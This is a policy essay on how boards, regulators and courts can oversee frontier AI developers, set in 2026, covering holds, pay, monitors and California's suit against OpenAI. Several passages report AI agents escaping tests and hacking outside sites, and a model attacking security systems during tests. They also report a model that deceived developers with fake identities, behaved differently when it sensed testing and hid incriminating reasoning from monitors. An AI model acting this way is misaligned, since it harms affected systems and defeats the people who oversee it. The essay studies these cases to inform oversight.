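Boards already set executive pay, so linking it to safety is one of the easier remedies to introduce. After serious intrusions into Microsoft's systems, its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that a third of the individual performance part of top executives' bonuses would depend on their cybersecurity work. That year Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the intrusions and received about $5 million, roughly half of what he would otherwise have got. His total pay still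 rose to about $79 million, most of it in shares.

Safety-linked pay is an even weaker incentive for the leaders of frontier developers. Sam Altman took no shares in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and has never depended much on what the company's board pays him. A $5 million bonus is 0.025 percent of an Anthropic founder's roughly $20 billion in shares. Even after the founders' charitable pledges, a bonus of that size is unlikely to persuade them to change a release date. Safety-linked pay should work better for people one or two levels below, such as the manager who approves a test without a monitor because the team is behind schedule.

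The choice of safety measure matters more than the size of the bonus. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig whose explosion in April 2010 killed eleven workers in the Gulf of Mexico. The following year the company told shareholders that, by its statistics, 2010 had been its best year for safety, and it paid its executives safety bonuses. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

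An AI developer that paid bonuses for a low number of incidents would have the same problem, and its managers could also lower the number by searching less. It would do better to reward prompt reporting, repairs finished on time and monitors that catch staged violations, all of which auditors can check. The board should also withhold part of each bonus for several years, so that a manager who hides a problem still loses money if somebody finds it later. Since 2015, British banking rules have similarly made senior bankers' bonuses recoverable for at least seven years.

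A board's control over computing power is harder for managers to ignore. The board approves the budget and the largest contracts, so it can reserve a share of the company's chips for safety research or cap the computing power for the next model until the safety work catches up. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the research team never got it and that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. A monthly statement of who used which machines would have shown this even to directors who didn't understand the research, though managers could still inflate the safety total by counting ordinary product testing.

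Safeguards need computing power too. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). If the budget doesn't cover that, every team with a deadline has a reason to want its monitoring turned off.

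### Holds

Of these remedies, OpenAI's SSC most clearly has the power to hold a release. Managers could undermine a hold by releasing the same model under a new name, giving it to thousands of "selected testers", or calling it a minor update that needs no approval. An effective order therefore identifies the model by its weights, covers any version built from them, and lists who may keep using it. It also specifies the tests the model must pass for the hold to end, so that the hold doesn't end just because the directors are tired of arguing.

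A hold on training or internal use is more severe because it stops work on future products as well as delaying a finished one. But developers save copies of a model as it trains, so they can stop a run and resume it later without losing the work. They mainly lose time and whatever the idle machines could have earned, though they can use some of those machines for other research. Outsiders can't see whether training has stopped, and a team might call a training run an "evaluation" or divide it into smaller runs that the order doesn't mention. Directors would therefore need records from the computing cluster, which an internal auditor can check without having to assess the model.

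Vague thresholds make holds easier to resist. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls a model's hacking ability critical if, among other things, it can exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said it was unclear whether the flaws exploited in the Hugging Face intrusion were severe enough to count. A board can avoid some of this problem by requiring a hold whenever managers can't show that the model is below the threshold.

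### Taking authority away from the chief executive

OpenAI's board could have a safety officer, instead of Altman, decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The board would appoint and pay the officer, and only the board could dismiss them. OpenAI moved slightly in this direction in 2024, when Altman left its safety committee.

When a board or trust transfers a decision from the chief executive to the safety officer, it should also transfer the staff and the budget. Otherwise the chief executive may still control everything the officer needs to make the decision well, including the testers, the computing power and the release schedule. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relays a Financial Times report that, after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work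 among senior staff on other teams. OpenAI said it was streamlining before its stock market listing. The new arrangement may work just as well, but the old team helped determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a board that relies on those thresholds should have to approve any such change.

Suspension removes the chief executive temporarily, usually on full pay, while someone else runs the company and investigators gather evidence. A board might use it if the chief executive was deleting messages or pressuring witnesses. Suspension often turns into dismissal. Audi suspended its chief executive, Rupert Stadler, after his arrest in the diesel emissions investigation in June 2018, and he had left permanently by October.

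OpenAI's employees might well have revolted if the board had suspended Altman in November 2023, as they did when it dismissed him, though a promise to hear his side by a fixed date would have given them less reason to. A suspended chief executive with loyal deputies can also keep running the company by telephone. OpenAI's reported two-thirds rule covers dismissal, and a lawyer for the chief executive could argue that an indefinite suspension amounts to the same thing. Setting a deadline for reinstating or dismissing him weakens that argument. Suspension costs almost as much as dismissal, so it does little to fill the gap between 10 and 120.

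### OpenAI's holds in 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed its own work several times between July and September 2026.

| Start | Trigger | What OpenAI held | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the July intrusion | Its models had broken into Hugging Face | Part of the training of its latest models, for two weeks | OpenAI strengthened its isolation and monitoring, then resumed |
| 7 August | Tests could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a coming model | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Work resumed as it met the controls, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September |
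| 25 September | Agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites | Training of its latest models | OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident of additional safeguards |
| 28 September | A newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did badly on alignment tests | The release planned for October | OpenAI dropped that release but kept the base model for later versions |

OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

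The August slowdown is the best example of a trigger working as intended. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced it the morning after staff concluded that they couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had. If the company had waited for certainty, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a critical model under weaker controls.

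The hold was also only partial. OpenAI let work that met the new controls continue, moved safety research into the secured environments first, and trained on a smaller scale to gather evidence. A board should probably do the same, because people who study a model's safety need access to it during the hold.

In September OpenAI gave a much vaguer condition for resuming. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) quotes its promise to restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and reports that it expected to pause again. The pause came after agents reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online and found access keys for government data at the Department of Education. Neither agency found that the agents had reached anything confidential. It is encouraging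 that OpenAI was willing to stop training over behaviour far less serious than the July intrusion. But nobody outside the company could tell from its statement when the condition had been met, so a board shouldn't accept an order worded that way.

OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual conference for software developers, which is about the worst time to do so commercially. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its instructions.

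### Who decided

Managers appear to have made all of these decisions. OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September all use "we" and don't mention the SSC. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman himself explained the August pause, writing that the company had always said it would act if models' capabilities outpaced safety work. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral".

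The committee may have been pressing managers in private, since it was overseeing the review of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that a model needs a safety review before each new stage of development, but only that the committee "may" oversee the results, which leaves managers a good deal of room.

There is little evidence on whether the SSC has ever used its power to halt a release. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He said it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The two delays he later testified about were requests, and managers didn't resist them. There is no public case of the committee halting a release against managers'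 wishes, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they would comply with such an order.

It matters who imposes a hold, because whoever imposed it usually decides when it ends. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested whether it would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Astra never did, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56 percent of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards. Less than four weeks after the release, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in the institute's own simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson reports that Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

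The British results don't prove that OpenAI lifted its hold too early, because the two sets of tests measured different things and Astra often seemed to know that the institute was testing it. OpenAI had amended its system card on 9 September to warn that finding no failures in its tests didn't establish that the model was reliable elsewhere. It also reported in the card that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. These are good reasons for someone other than the people waiting to release a model to judge whether a hold should end.

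OpenAI has since made that easier. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will get deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems, and that METR will assess alignment and monitoring with a focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). The SSC could require METR's report before a hold on such a run ends. Otherwise, the evaluators may find a serious problem only after training has resumed.

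### What Anthropic's trust can do by itself

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't order any of the ten remedies. It can ask for records, and as a shareholder it has a limited legal right to some of them, but the trustees can't question an engineer, halt a release or cut a bonus on their own authority. The directors can do all of this. When all four of the trust's board seats are filled, the directors in those seats can order a hold even if the founders' three directors object.

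The trust's own remedies all concern directors. It can send written questions to the four it elected, replace one of them, or replace all four. Trustees can also resign publicly or criticise the company, as far as any duties of confidentiality allow. Public resignations have worked elsewhere, at least for a while. Nine members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned in June 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools, and Axon paused the project.

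Because replacing directors is slow, the trust would get more from its power to do so by saying in advance what it expects of them. It could announce, for example, that it will not keep any director who votes to release a highly capable model before reading an outside evaluator's full report. The directors would still decide about each model for themselves, as the law requires, but they would know which votes might lead the trust to replace them. Publishing the rule would make it more embarrassing for the trustees to ignore it.

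### Expertise, rivals and excuses

Most directors can't judge an alignment test, and a board that ordered holds at random would do a lot of damage. But a hold can be justified even when the problem probably isn't real. With the numbers from the start of this section, a hold is worth using once the expected harm passes 10 units. If a real problem would do 100 units of harm, the chance that it is real only has to exceed 10 percent. For dismissal, that chance would have to exceed 120 percent, so even certainty wouldn't justify it.

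Directors still shouldn't impose a hold over every rumour, because each false alarm makes managers less cooperative and the next hold less likely to last. They need enough expertise to tell a 10 percent risk from a 0.1 percent one, and they can hire people who have it. Kolter runs a university machine learning department and Paul Christiano has spent years on alignment research, though both serve part-time. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and one of OpenAI's sharper critics, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

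The worry that a delay will help rivals is harder to answer. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson thinks Anthropic might take advantage of a delay, and that the companies further behind, Google, SpaceX's AI division and Meta, have huge incentives to push past safety concerns. In *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026), Nick Mo, who runs the security company Ridge, argues that open models already give criminals similar abilities, so limiting legitimate customers only makes defence harder. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, cites the need to build defences against other AI as a reason to train smarter models quickly, but Willison (2026) also quotes him as saying this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

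How much these arguments matter depends on the kind of harm. If a board is worried that criminals will misuse a model, and a rival will offer the same abilities in two months, a hold averts at most two months of harm, and the directors should use that smaller figure in their calculation. If they are worried that their own company's agents will break out of a test, the rival's schedule makes almost no difference. A hold at OpenAI in June would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion whatever Anthropic was doing.

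The events of August also suggest that rivals don't always press on when one company slows down. On 14 August Anthropic said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. By 2 September it had revealed that it too had temporarily paused some advanced training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing the slowdown. It described the cost of its new security work as great, and experts told Fortune (2026) that computing for its investigation of the July intrusion had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. These costs don't include the cost of losing customers during a delay, which could be much larger for a six-month hold.

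A board with ten remedies can also use the mild ones to avoid the severe ones. Directors can commission and discuss one report after another without doing more, and the minutes may still protect them in court. John Strand, the security company owner, told Muncaster that frontier companies had warned everybody else about the need for safeguards more than a year earlier but had not adopted them themselves. He wants meaningful outside oversight, and the case for it is stronger when a board only ever asks questions.

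The best protection is to decide the next step in advance. At Larkfield, with ten days until release, the directors could demand the logs within 24 hours and have an outside expert question the engineer on the third day. If the expert still can't explain the three runs by the fifth day, the hold starts automatically, and the directors have to vote to lift it. A director who wants the release to go ahead must then persuade a majority, and can't just wait for the others to run out of time. The directors should skip early steps, such as a written condition with a 30-day deadline, when the danger is obvious, for example when a model is already inside another company's servers.

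## What regulators and courts can order

Larkfield's directors might lift the hold after a day, or never impose one. A regulator or court can then intervene without the company's consent, but it can order only what the law allows.

### Starting with persuasion

The best-known theory of how regulators should use sanctions comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They drew enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, officials explain the rules and persuade companies to follow them. If persuasion fails, officials move up to warnings, fines, prosecution, licence suspension and finally revocation. They move back down when the company's conduct improves, so it always has something to gain by cooperating.

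Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works best when everyone knows the regulator could do something much worse. Suppose Larkfield would have to spend $20 million to isolate its test machines properly. If the worst sanction is a $1 million fine, Larkfield saves $19 million by refusing, even if the fine is certain. If refusing carries a 10 percent chance of a shutdown that would cost $500 million, the expected cost of refusing is $50 million. Larkfield should then spend the money, and the regulator may never have to order the shutdown.

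The main criticism of the pyramid is that climbing it one step at a time takes too long when the first serious failure could be a disaster. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black made this point in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). They added that a company's conduct may depend more on its culture or its competitors than on the regulator's last action, which seems likely for frontier AI companies. Braithwaite treats starting with mild measures as a presumption that a grave enough danger can override, but this answers the first objection only if officials recognise the danger in time.

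Companies also have to believe that a government would use the sanctions at the top of the pyramid. A government might hesitate to shut down a model that hospitals and banks use every day, much as governments hesitated to let large banks fail in 2008.

### Banks and their capital ratios

A bank's capital is roughly the part of its funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before they reach depositors. During the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many institutions stay open after they had lost their capital, and the losses grew. In 1991 Congress responded with a system called prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to act once a bank's capital falls below set levels.

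| Category | Capital as a share of all assets | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalised | 5 percent or more | 10 percent or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4 percent or more | 8 percent or more | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4 percent | Below 8 percent | A plan to restore capital within 45 days, limits on growth and no dividends |
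| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3 percent | Below 6 percent | At least one further measure, such as a forced sale of shares, a merger or new directors and officers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2 percent or less, on a stricter definition of capital | Not used | A receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless regulators document a better course |

Regulators also use two other ratios, and a bank's worst ratio determines its category. A receiver takes control of the bank and sells it or winds it up.

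For example, a bank with $10 billion in assets and $550 million in capital has a capital ratio of 5.5 percent. If it loses $200 million, the ratio falls to about 3.6 percent, and the bank has 45 days to produce a plan. Another $100 million loss brings the ratio to about 2.6 percent, and the regulator has to choose a harsher measure. After a further $70 million loss, the ratio is below 2 percent and the 90 days begin. The ratio triggers each step, so nobody has to decide whether the bank's managers are good people or whether the problem is serious enough to mention.

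The evidence that this has cut losses is weak. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on the bank failures that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It found that every bank that went through the process because of falling capital and then failed had cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as the losses from banks that failed without going through it. The evidence that the rules made banks more cautious beforehand is better. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques (2001) found that American banks raised their capital ratios in response to the rules without taking on more credit risk to compensate.

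The most likely reason for the disappointing losses is that capital levels show problems late. A bank's accounts can look healthy for months after its loans have gone bad. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised when it collapsed in March 2023, because its capital figures left out about $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to keep. Supervisors had noticed other weaknesses, and the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, but those warnings had no automatic consequences.

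### Nuclear plants and coloured findings

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tries to measure danger more directly. Under a system it introduced in 2000, inspectors who find a fault at a power reactor estimate how much it increased the yearly chance of core damage, and give the finding a colour.

| Colour | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | Usual response |
| --- | --- | --- |
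| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | The plant fixes the fault, and normal inspections continue |
| White | Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Inspectors return to check the cause and the repair |
| Yellow | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | A broader inspection, including whether the same cause affects other equipment |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | An inspection of the whole plant and its safety culture, often with formal orders |

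Suppose a backup pump is out of order for 73 days, a fifth of a year. Without it, the chance of core damage is 2 in 100,000 a year higher than normal. The fault therefore added a fifth of that, or 4 in 1,000,000, which makes the finding white. Lesser findings can add up, so that three whites count about as much as one yellow. If the plant's performance becomes unacceptable, the NRC shuts it down.

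The NRC can also ease its oversight when a plant's owner fixes the problems. In 2013 a crane at Arkansas Nuclear One dropped a generator part weighing more than 500 tons, killing a worker and damaging equipment. After yellow findings for that accident and for poor flood protection, the NRC put the plant under its most intensive inspection for reactors still allowed to run. It returned the plant to normal inspection in 2018, once the owner had made the repairs.

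American reactors have become safer on most measures since the 1980s, but the improvement began before the NRC introduced its colour-coded ratings, so the ratings can't be the only cause. The system also depends on someone looking in the right place. The corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant received a red finding only after workers had discovered the hole. The NRC later fined the owner $5.45 million, far less than the roughly $600 million that the two-year shutdown cost it in repairs and replacement power.

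### The missing measure for AI

Both systems have a measure that the regulator and the industry broadly accept, and it triggers a response without a new argument each time. AI safety has no such measure. The number of operations used in training indicates a model's size but not its behavior. Tests of dangerous abilities differ between companies and go out of date within months. Counting incidents rewards companies that don't look for them.

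Regulators are even further from being able to use a probability like the NRC's for frontier AI. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because thousands of similar pumps have run for decades, and a pump behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and that many safety practices are still new, so they recommend starting with broad principles and moving towards specific rules later. They concede that principles cost more to enforce and give companies less certainty.

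A regulator could still attach automatic responses to lapses in precautions, which are easier to observe than danger. It might issue a white finding for one hacking test run without a monitor and require a written explanation within ten days. Three such lapses in a quarter would bring a yellow finding, and an outsider would then check all hacking tests. If an agent ever got out of the company's systems, a red finding would stop the tests until the outsider was satisfied with the containment. At OpenAI in 2026, the unmonitored tests alone would have led to an outside check well before July, if the company had counted them honestly. However, a model can be dangerous even with every monitor switched on, so a green finding would mean less than it does at a reactor.

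### Independent monitors

A settlement or court order may require a company to accept an independent monitor, an outsider who checks that it complies with the terms. Monitors suit AI fairly well, because a judge who can't assess a test environment can appoint an expert to do it.

There is little evidence on whether monitors work. The US Justice Department often requires a monitor when it agrees not to prosecute a company, but GAO found in 2009 that the department had no measures of whether these agreements worked. Some of the better evidence comes from policing. Zachary Powell, Michele Meitl and John Worrall (2017) studied 23 American police forces under federal court supervision, which usually includes a monitor, and found that supervision was associated with 23 to 36 percent fewer civil rights lawsuits. Those forces were changing their training and rules at the same time, so the monitors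 may account for only part of the difference. The result also may not carry over to AI companies, which, unlike police forces, can threaten to release their next product from another country.

In 2013 a federal judge found Apple liable for conspiring to fix e-book prices and appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, to monitor its compliance with competition law. Apple complained about his fee of $1,100 an hour and his requests to interview senior executives, and asked the courts to remove him, but they refused. In 2015 Bromwich reported that Apple's compliance programme had improved substantially, and the Justice Department let the monitoring end.

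Facebook had agreed with the Federal Trade Commission to have its privacy controls reviewed by an outside firm every two years. It chose and paid the accounting firm PwC, which concluded that the controls worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. PwC had relied heavily on what Facebook told it. A court that orders monitoring of an AI developer should therefore choose the monitor itself and give them access to logs as well as managers.

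### Removing officers and limiting growth

American bank regulators can remove a bank's officers or directors and ban them from the whole industry. They must show misconduct, such as an unsafe practice or a breach of duty, that harmed or endangered the bank or its depositors, or enriched the person. They must also show that the person was dishonest or wilfully or persistently disregarded the bank's safety. The person gets a hearing and can appeal, but regulators can suspend them immediately to protect the bank or its depositors.

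The ban often comes after the person has left. John Stumpf resigned as chief executive of Wells Fargo in October 2016 over the unauthorised accounts, and accepted a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million penalty in January 2020. The ban may deter other chief executives, but it did not change how the bank was run in the meantime.

The Federal Reserve had more effect on Wells Fargo itself. In February 2018 it barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until the bank repaired its controls. It also announced that the bank would replace four directors. The cap lasted more than seven years. It resembles a hold on a model, because the bank could keep serving customers but couldn't expand, and every quarter of delay cost its shareholders money.

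No regulator has a comparable power to remove the head of an AI developer. One argument for creating one is that employees couldn't get a banned chief executive reinstated by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 after the board fired theirs. But officials could misuse the power against executives they disliked for political reasons. The banking version offers some protection against this because it requires proof, a hearing and judicial review.

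### The EU's ladder of measures

The EU AI Act's powers come closest to the pyramid. Before requiring anything, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer promises to fix the problem, the European Commission can make the promise binding. The Commission can also require the developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic danger. Its strongest powers are to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it.

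The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a measure, refuses it documents or access to a model, or gives it incorrect information. For a large developer, the fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The fine for withholding information is particularly useful because it means a company can't avoid stronger remedies just by answering slowly.

These powers have applied only since August 2026, so companies have had little chance to see how the Commission will use them. They also cover only the EU market. The Commission could keep a model from European customers, but that wouldn't make a company in San Francisco stop training it or better isolate an internal test. A developer that earns much of its revenue in Europe still has a strong reason to cooperate.

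### California, New York and federal pre-emption

California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws mainly punish companies for failing to publish required information or report incidents, or for breaking their own published safety frameworks.

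The last of these depends heavily on what a company has put in its framework, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising the state less. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI risks SB 53 penalties if it breaches the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote to comply with the law. OpenAI's stricter Preparedness Framework commits it to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level of danger, but the framework written for SB 53 leaves this commitment out.

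Congress could take some of these powers away from the states, because a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law (pre-emption). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and by May 2026 the department and Elon Musk's xAI were both fighting Colorado's AI law in court, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). But a president's order can't cancel a state law by itself. In mid-November Congress was still debating what to do. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that some members had proposed requiring independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models.

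SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be the most exposed to pre-emption, because they apply only to AI. General laws on consumer protection, nuisance and charities would have a better chance of surviving. The ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop, exempted generally applicable laws. Whether pre-emption would weaken oversight depends on what replaced the state laws. Compulsory audits would do more for oversight than a $1 million fine. But the White House's agreement with the major companies isn't binding, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

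### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California became the first state to sue over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case against both the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial company in San Francisco Superior Court, using two old, general laws.

The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it deliberately left out the protections in its released models and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026)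 reports that Bonta also accuses the company of not running the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for. The fraud claim can therefore cover promises that OpenAI left out of the document it wrote for SB 53.

The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. According to IBTimes UK, he cites the Hugging Face intrusion and several others, including one in June in which agents accessed non-public data on Australian government websites. The complaint also describes agents gaining administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

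Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, the return of money OpenAI gained through the conduct, and a court order to stop the conduct and remove the danger. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. The Unfair Competition Law gives California judges wide powers, including the power to appoint a receiver. A receiver for OpenAI is very unlikely, but a court-appointed monitor would be a fairly modest use of the same authority.

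Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office still hadn't received answers to detailed questions about the incidents. According to Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the complaint says OpenAI sent only public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. NPR reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

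OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaviour by agents. He also said that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. Pusateri has objected that the suit singles out OpenAI, and Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed intrusions by their models. Those disclosures may persuade a judge that the problem is hard, but a company that breaks the law usually can't defend itself by pointing to others that did the same.

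The case is at its earliest stage, and these are allegations. IBTimes UK noted the day after the filing that no court had ruled on any of them. OpenAI's account differs from the complaint on at least one point. The complaint says OpenAI learned it had lost control after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, whereas OpenAI says its own monitoring led it to the connection.

The claim about misleading statements looks stronger. A court can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of written reasoning didn't run on the tests in question. The emails in which two employees warned executives about unmonitored tests would help Bonta show that the company knew. The outcome will still depend largely on the exact wording of OpenAI's assurances.

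Nuisance law is less predictable and often slow. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, and other local governments in California joined the case. They won at trial, and the last three companies settled for $305 million in 2019. An AI developer might release dozens of models in the nineteen years that case took. Bonta can ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the trial. If a public official is enforcing a law that provides for injunctions and is reasonably likely to win, California judges presume that the danger to the public outweighs the harm to the company unless the company shows otherwise.

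### Other states and the memorandum

Delaware's attorney general has also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2 November 2026). Her office had approved the company's restructuring a year earlier.

Alabama acted earlier, issuing a subpoena in August under its law against deceptive trade practices. One of its 16 requests is for the names of everyone who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Investigators understandably want those witnesses, but an engineer who used an anonymous channel, or who only wanted to warn her manager, may not want her name in a state's files. The state would do better to invite employees to come forward and to ask the company for their warnings with the names removed.

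Alabama was also one of the fifteen states whose attorneys general wrote to OpenAI after the intrusion. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, they called on the company to stop the tests that had led to the intrusion until it could show that it could run them safely. That is a sensible condition for a hold, but OpenAI could lawfully refuse a request made by letter.

Most of the other state cases concern ChatGPT's effect on its users. Eight states sued in October, alleging that the chatbot had coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Florida had sued in June on ten counts, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable. That claim comes closest of any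 in these cases to how bank regulators pursue individuals, though a judgment against Altman wouldn't remove him from his job.

California has shown no public sign of enforcing the memorandum it signed with OpenAI in October 2025. When Attorney General Bonta announced the agreement, he said it ensured that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Thirteen months later he was suing OpenAI for neglecting safety, but under unfair competition and nuisance law.

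He may have had practical reasons. To show that directors had put shareholders' interests ahead of the mission in a safety decision, he would need evidence of what they considered, and OpenAI had given him very little. Possibly no director considered the July tests at all. The Unfair Competition Law lets him sue over the company's conduct without proving what any director was thinking, and it provides for penalties. But the memorandum would be the better basis for demanding changes in oversight, such as full-time staff for the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Not For Private Gain lists staffing among the resources the commercial company agreed to provide.

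Naming the Foundation as a defendant is slightly awkward because it is supposed to restrain the company, and any penalty it pays comes out of charitable assets that the attorney general also has a duty to protect. But a Foundation that might have to answer in court for the company's tests has more reason to ask about them.

### Penalties compared with revenue

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, or roughly $1.5 million an hour.

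| Penalty | Amount | Time OpenAI took to earn it in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California suit, if each of 80 losses of control counts as one violation by each of the two defendants | $400,000 | 16 minutes |
| SB 53, maximum for one violation | $1 million | 40 minutes |
| RAISE Act, maximum for a repeat violation | $3 million | 2 hours |
| EU AI Act, maximum of 3 percent of turnover | $390 million | 11 days |

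The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover, while the American maximums per violation do not depend on its size. For Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, which had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, the EU maximum would be about $12 billion if the Commission counted the whole group's turnover.

The figure for the California suit could be far too low, because judges have a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as one violation. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million in penalties for misleading doctors and patients about surgical mesh. He counted about 275,000 misleading communications at $1,250 each, and an appeal court later cut the total to $302 million. If a court counted OpenAI's statements to the public similarly, instead of counting escaped agents, the penalty could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. Recovering profits may be harder,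 since OpenAI spent more than it earned in 2025 and the state would have to work out what the unsafe testing was worth to the company.

An injunction would probably hurt OpenAI more than any of these payments except the largest. If a judge barred the company from running hacking tests until an outsider approved their containment, and approval took two months, OpenAI might have to delay a model meant to bring in billions of dollars. The order would have to be specific enough for OpenAI to follow and for the judge to enforce, so Bonta would struggle to draft it well until he knows how the tests work.

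## Preparing for a change of chief executive

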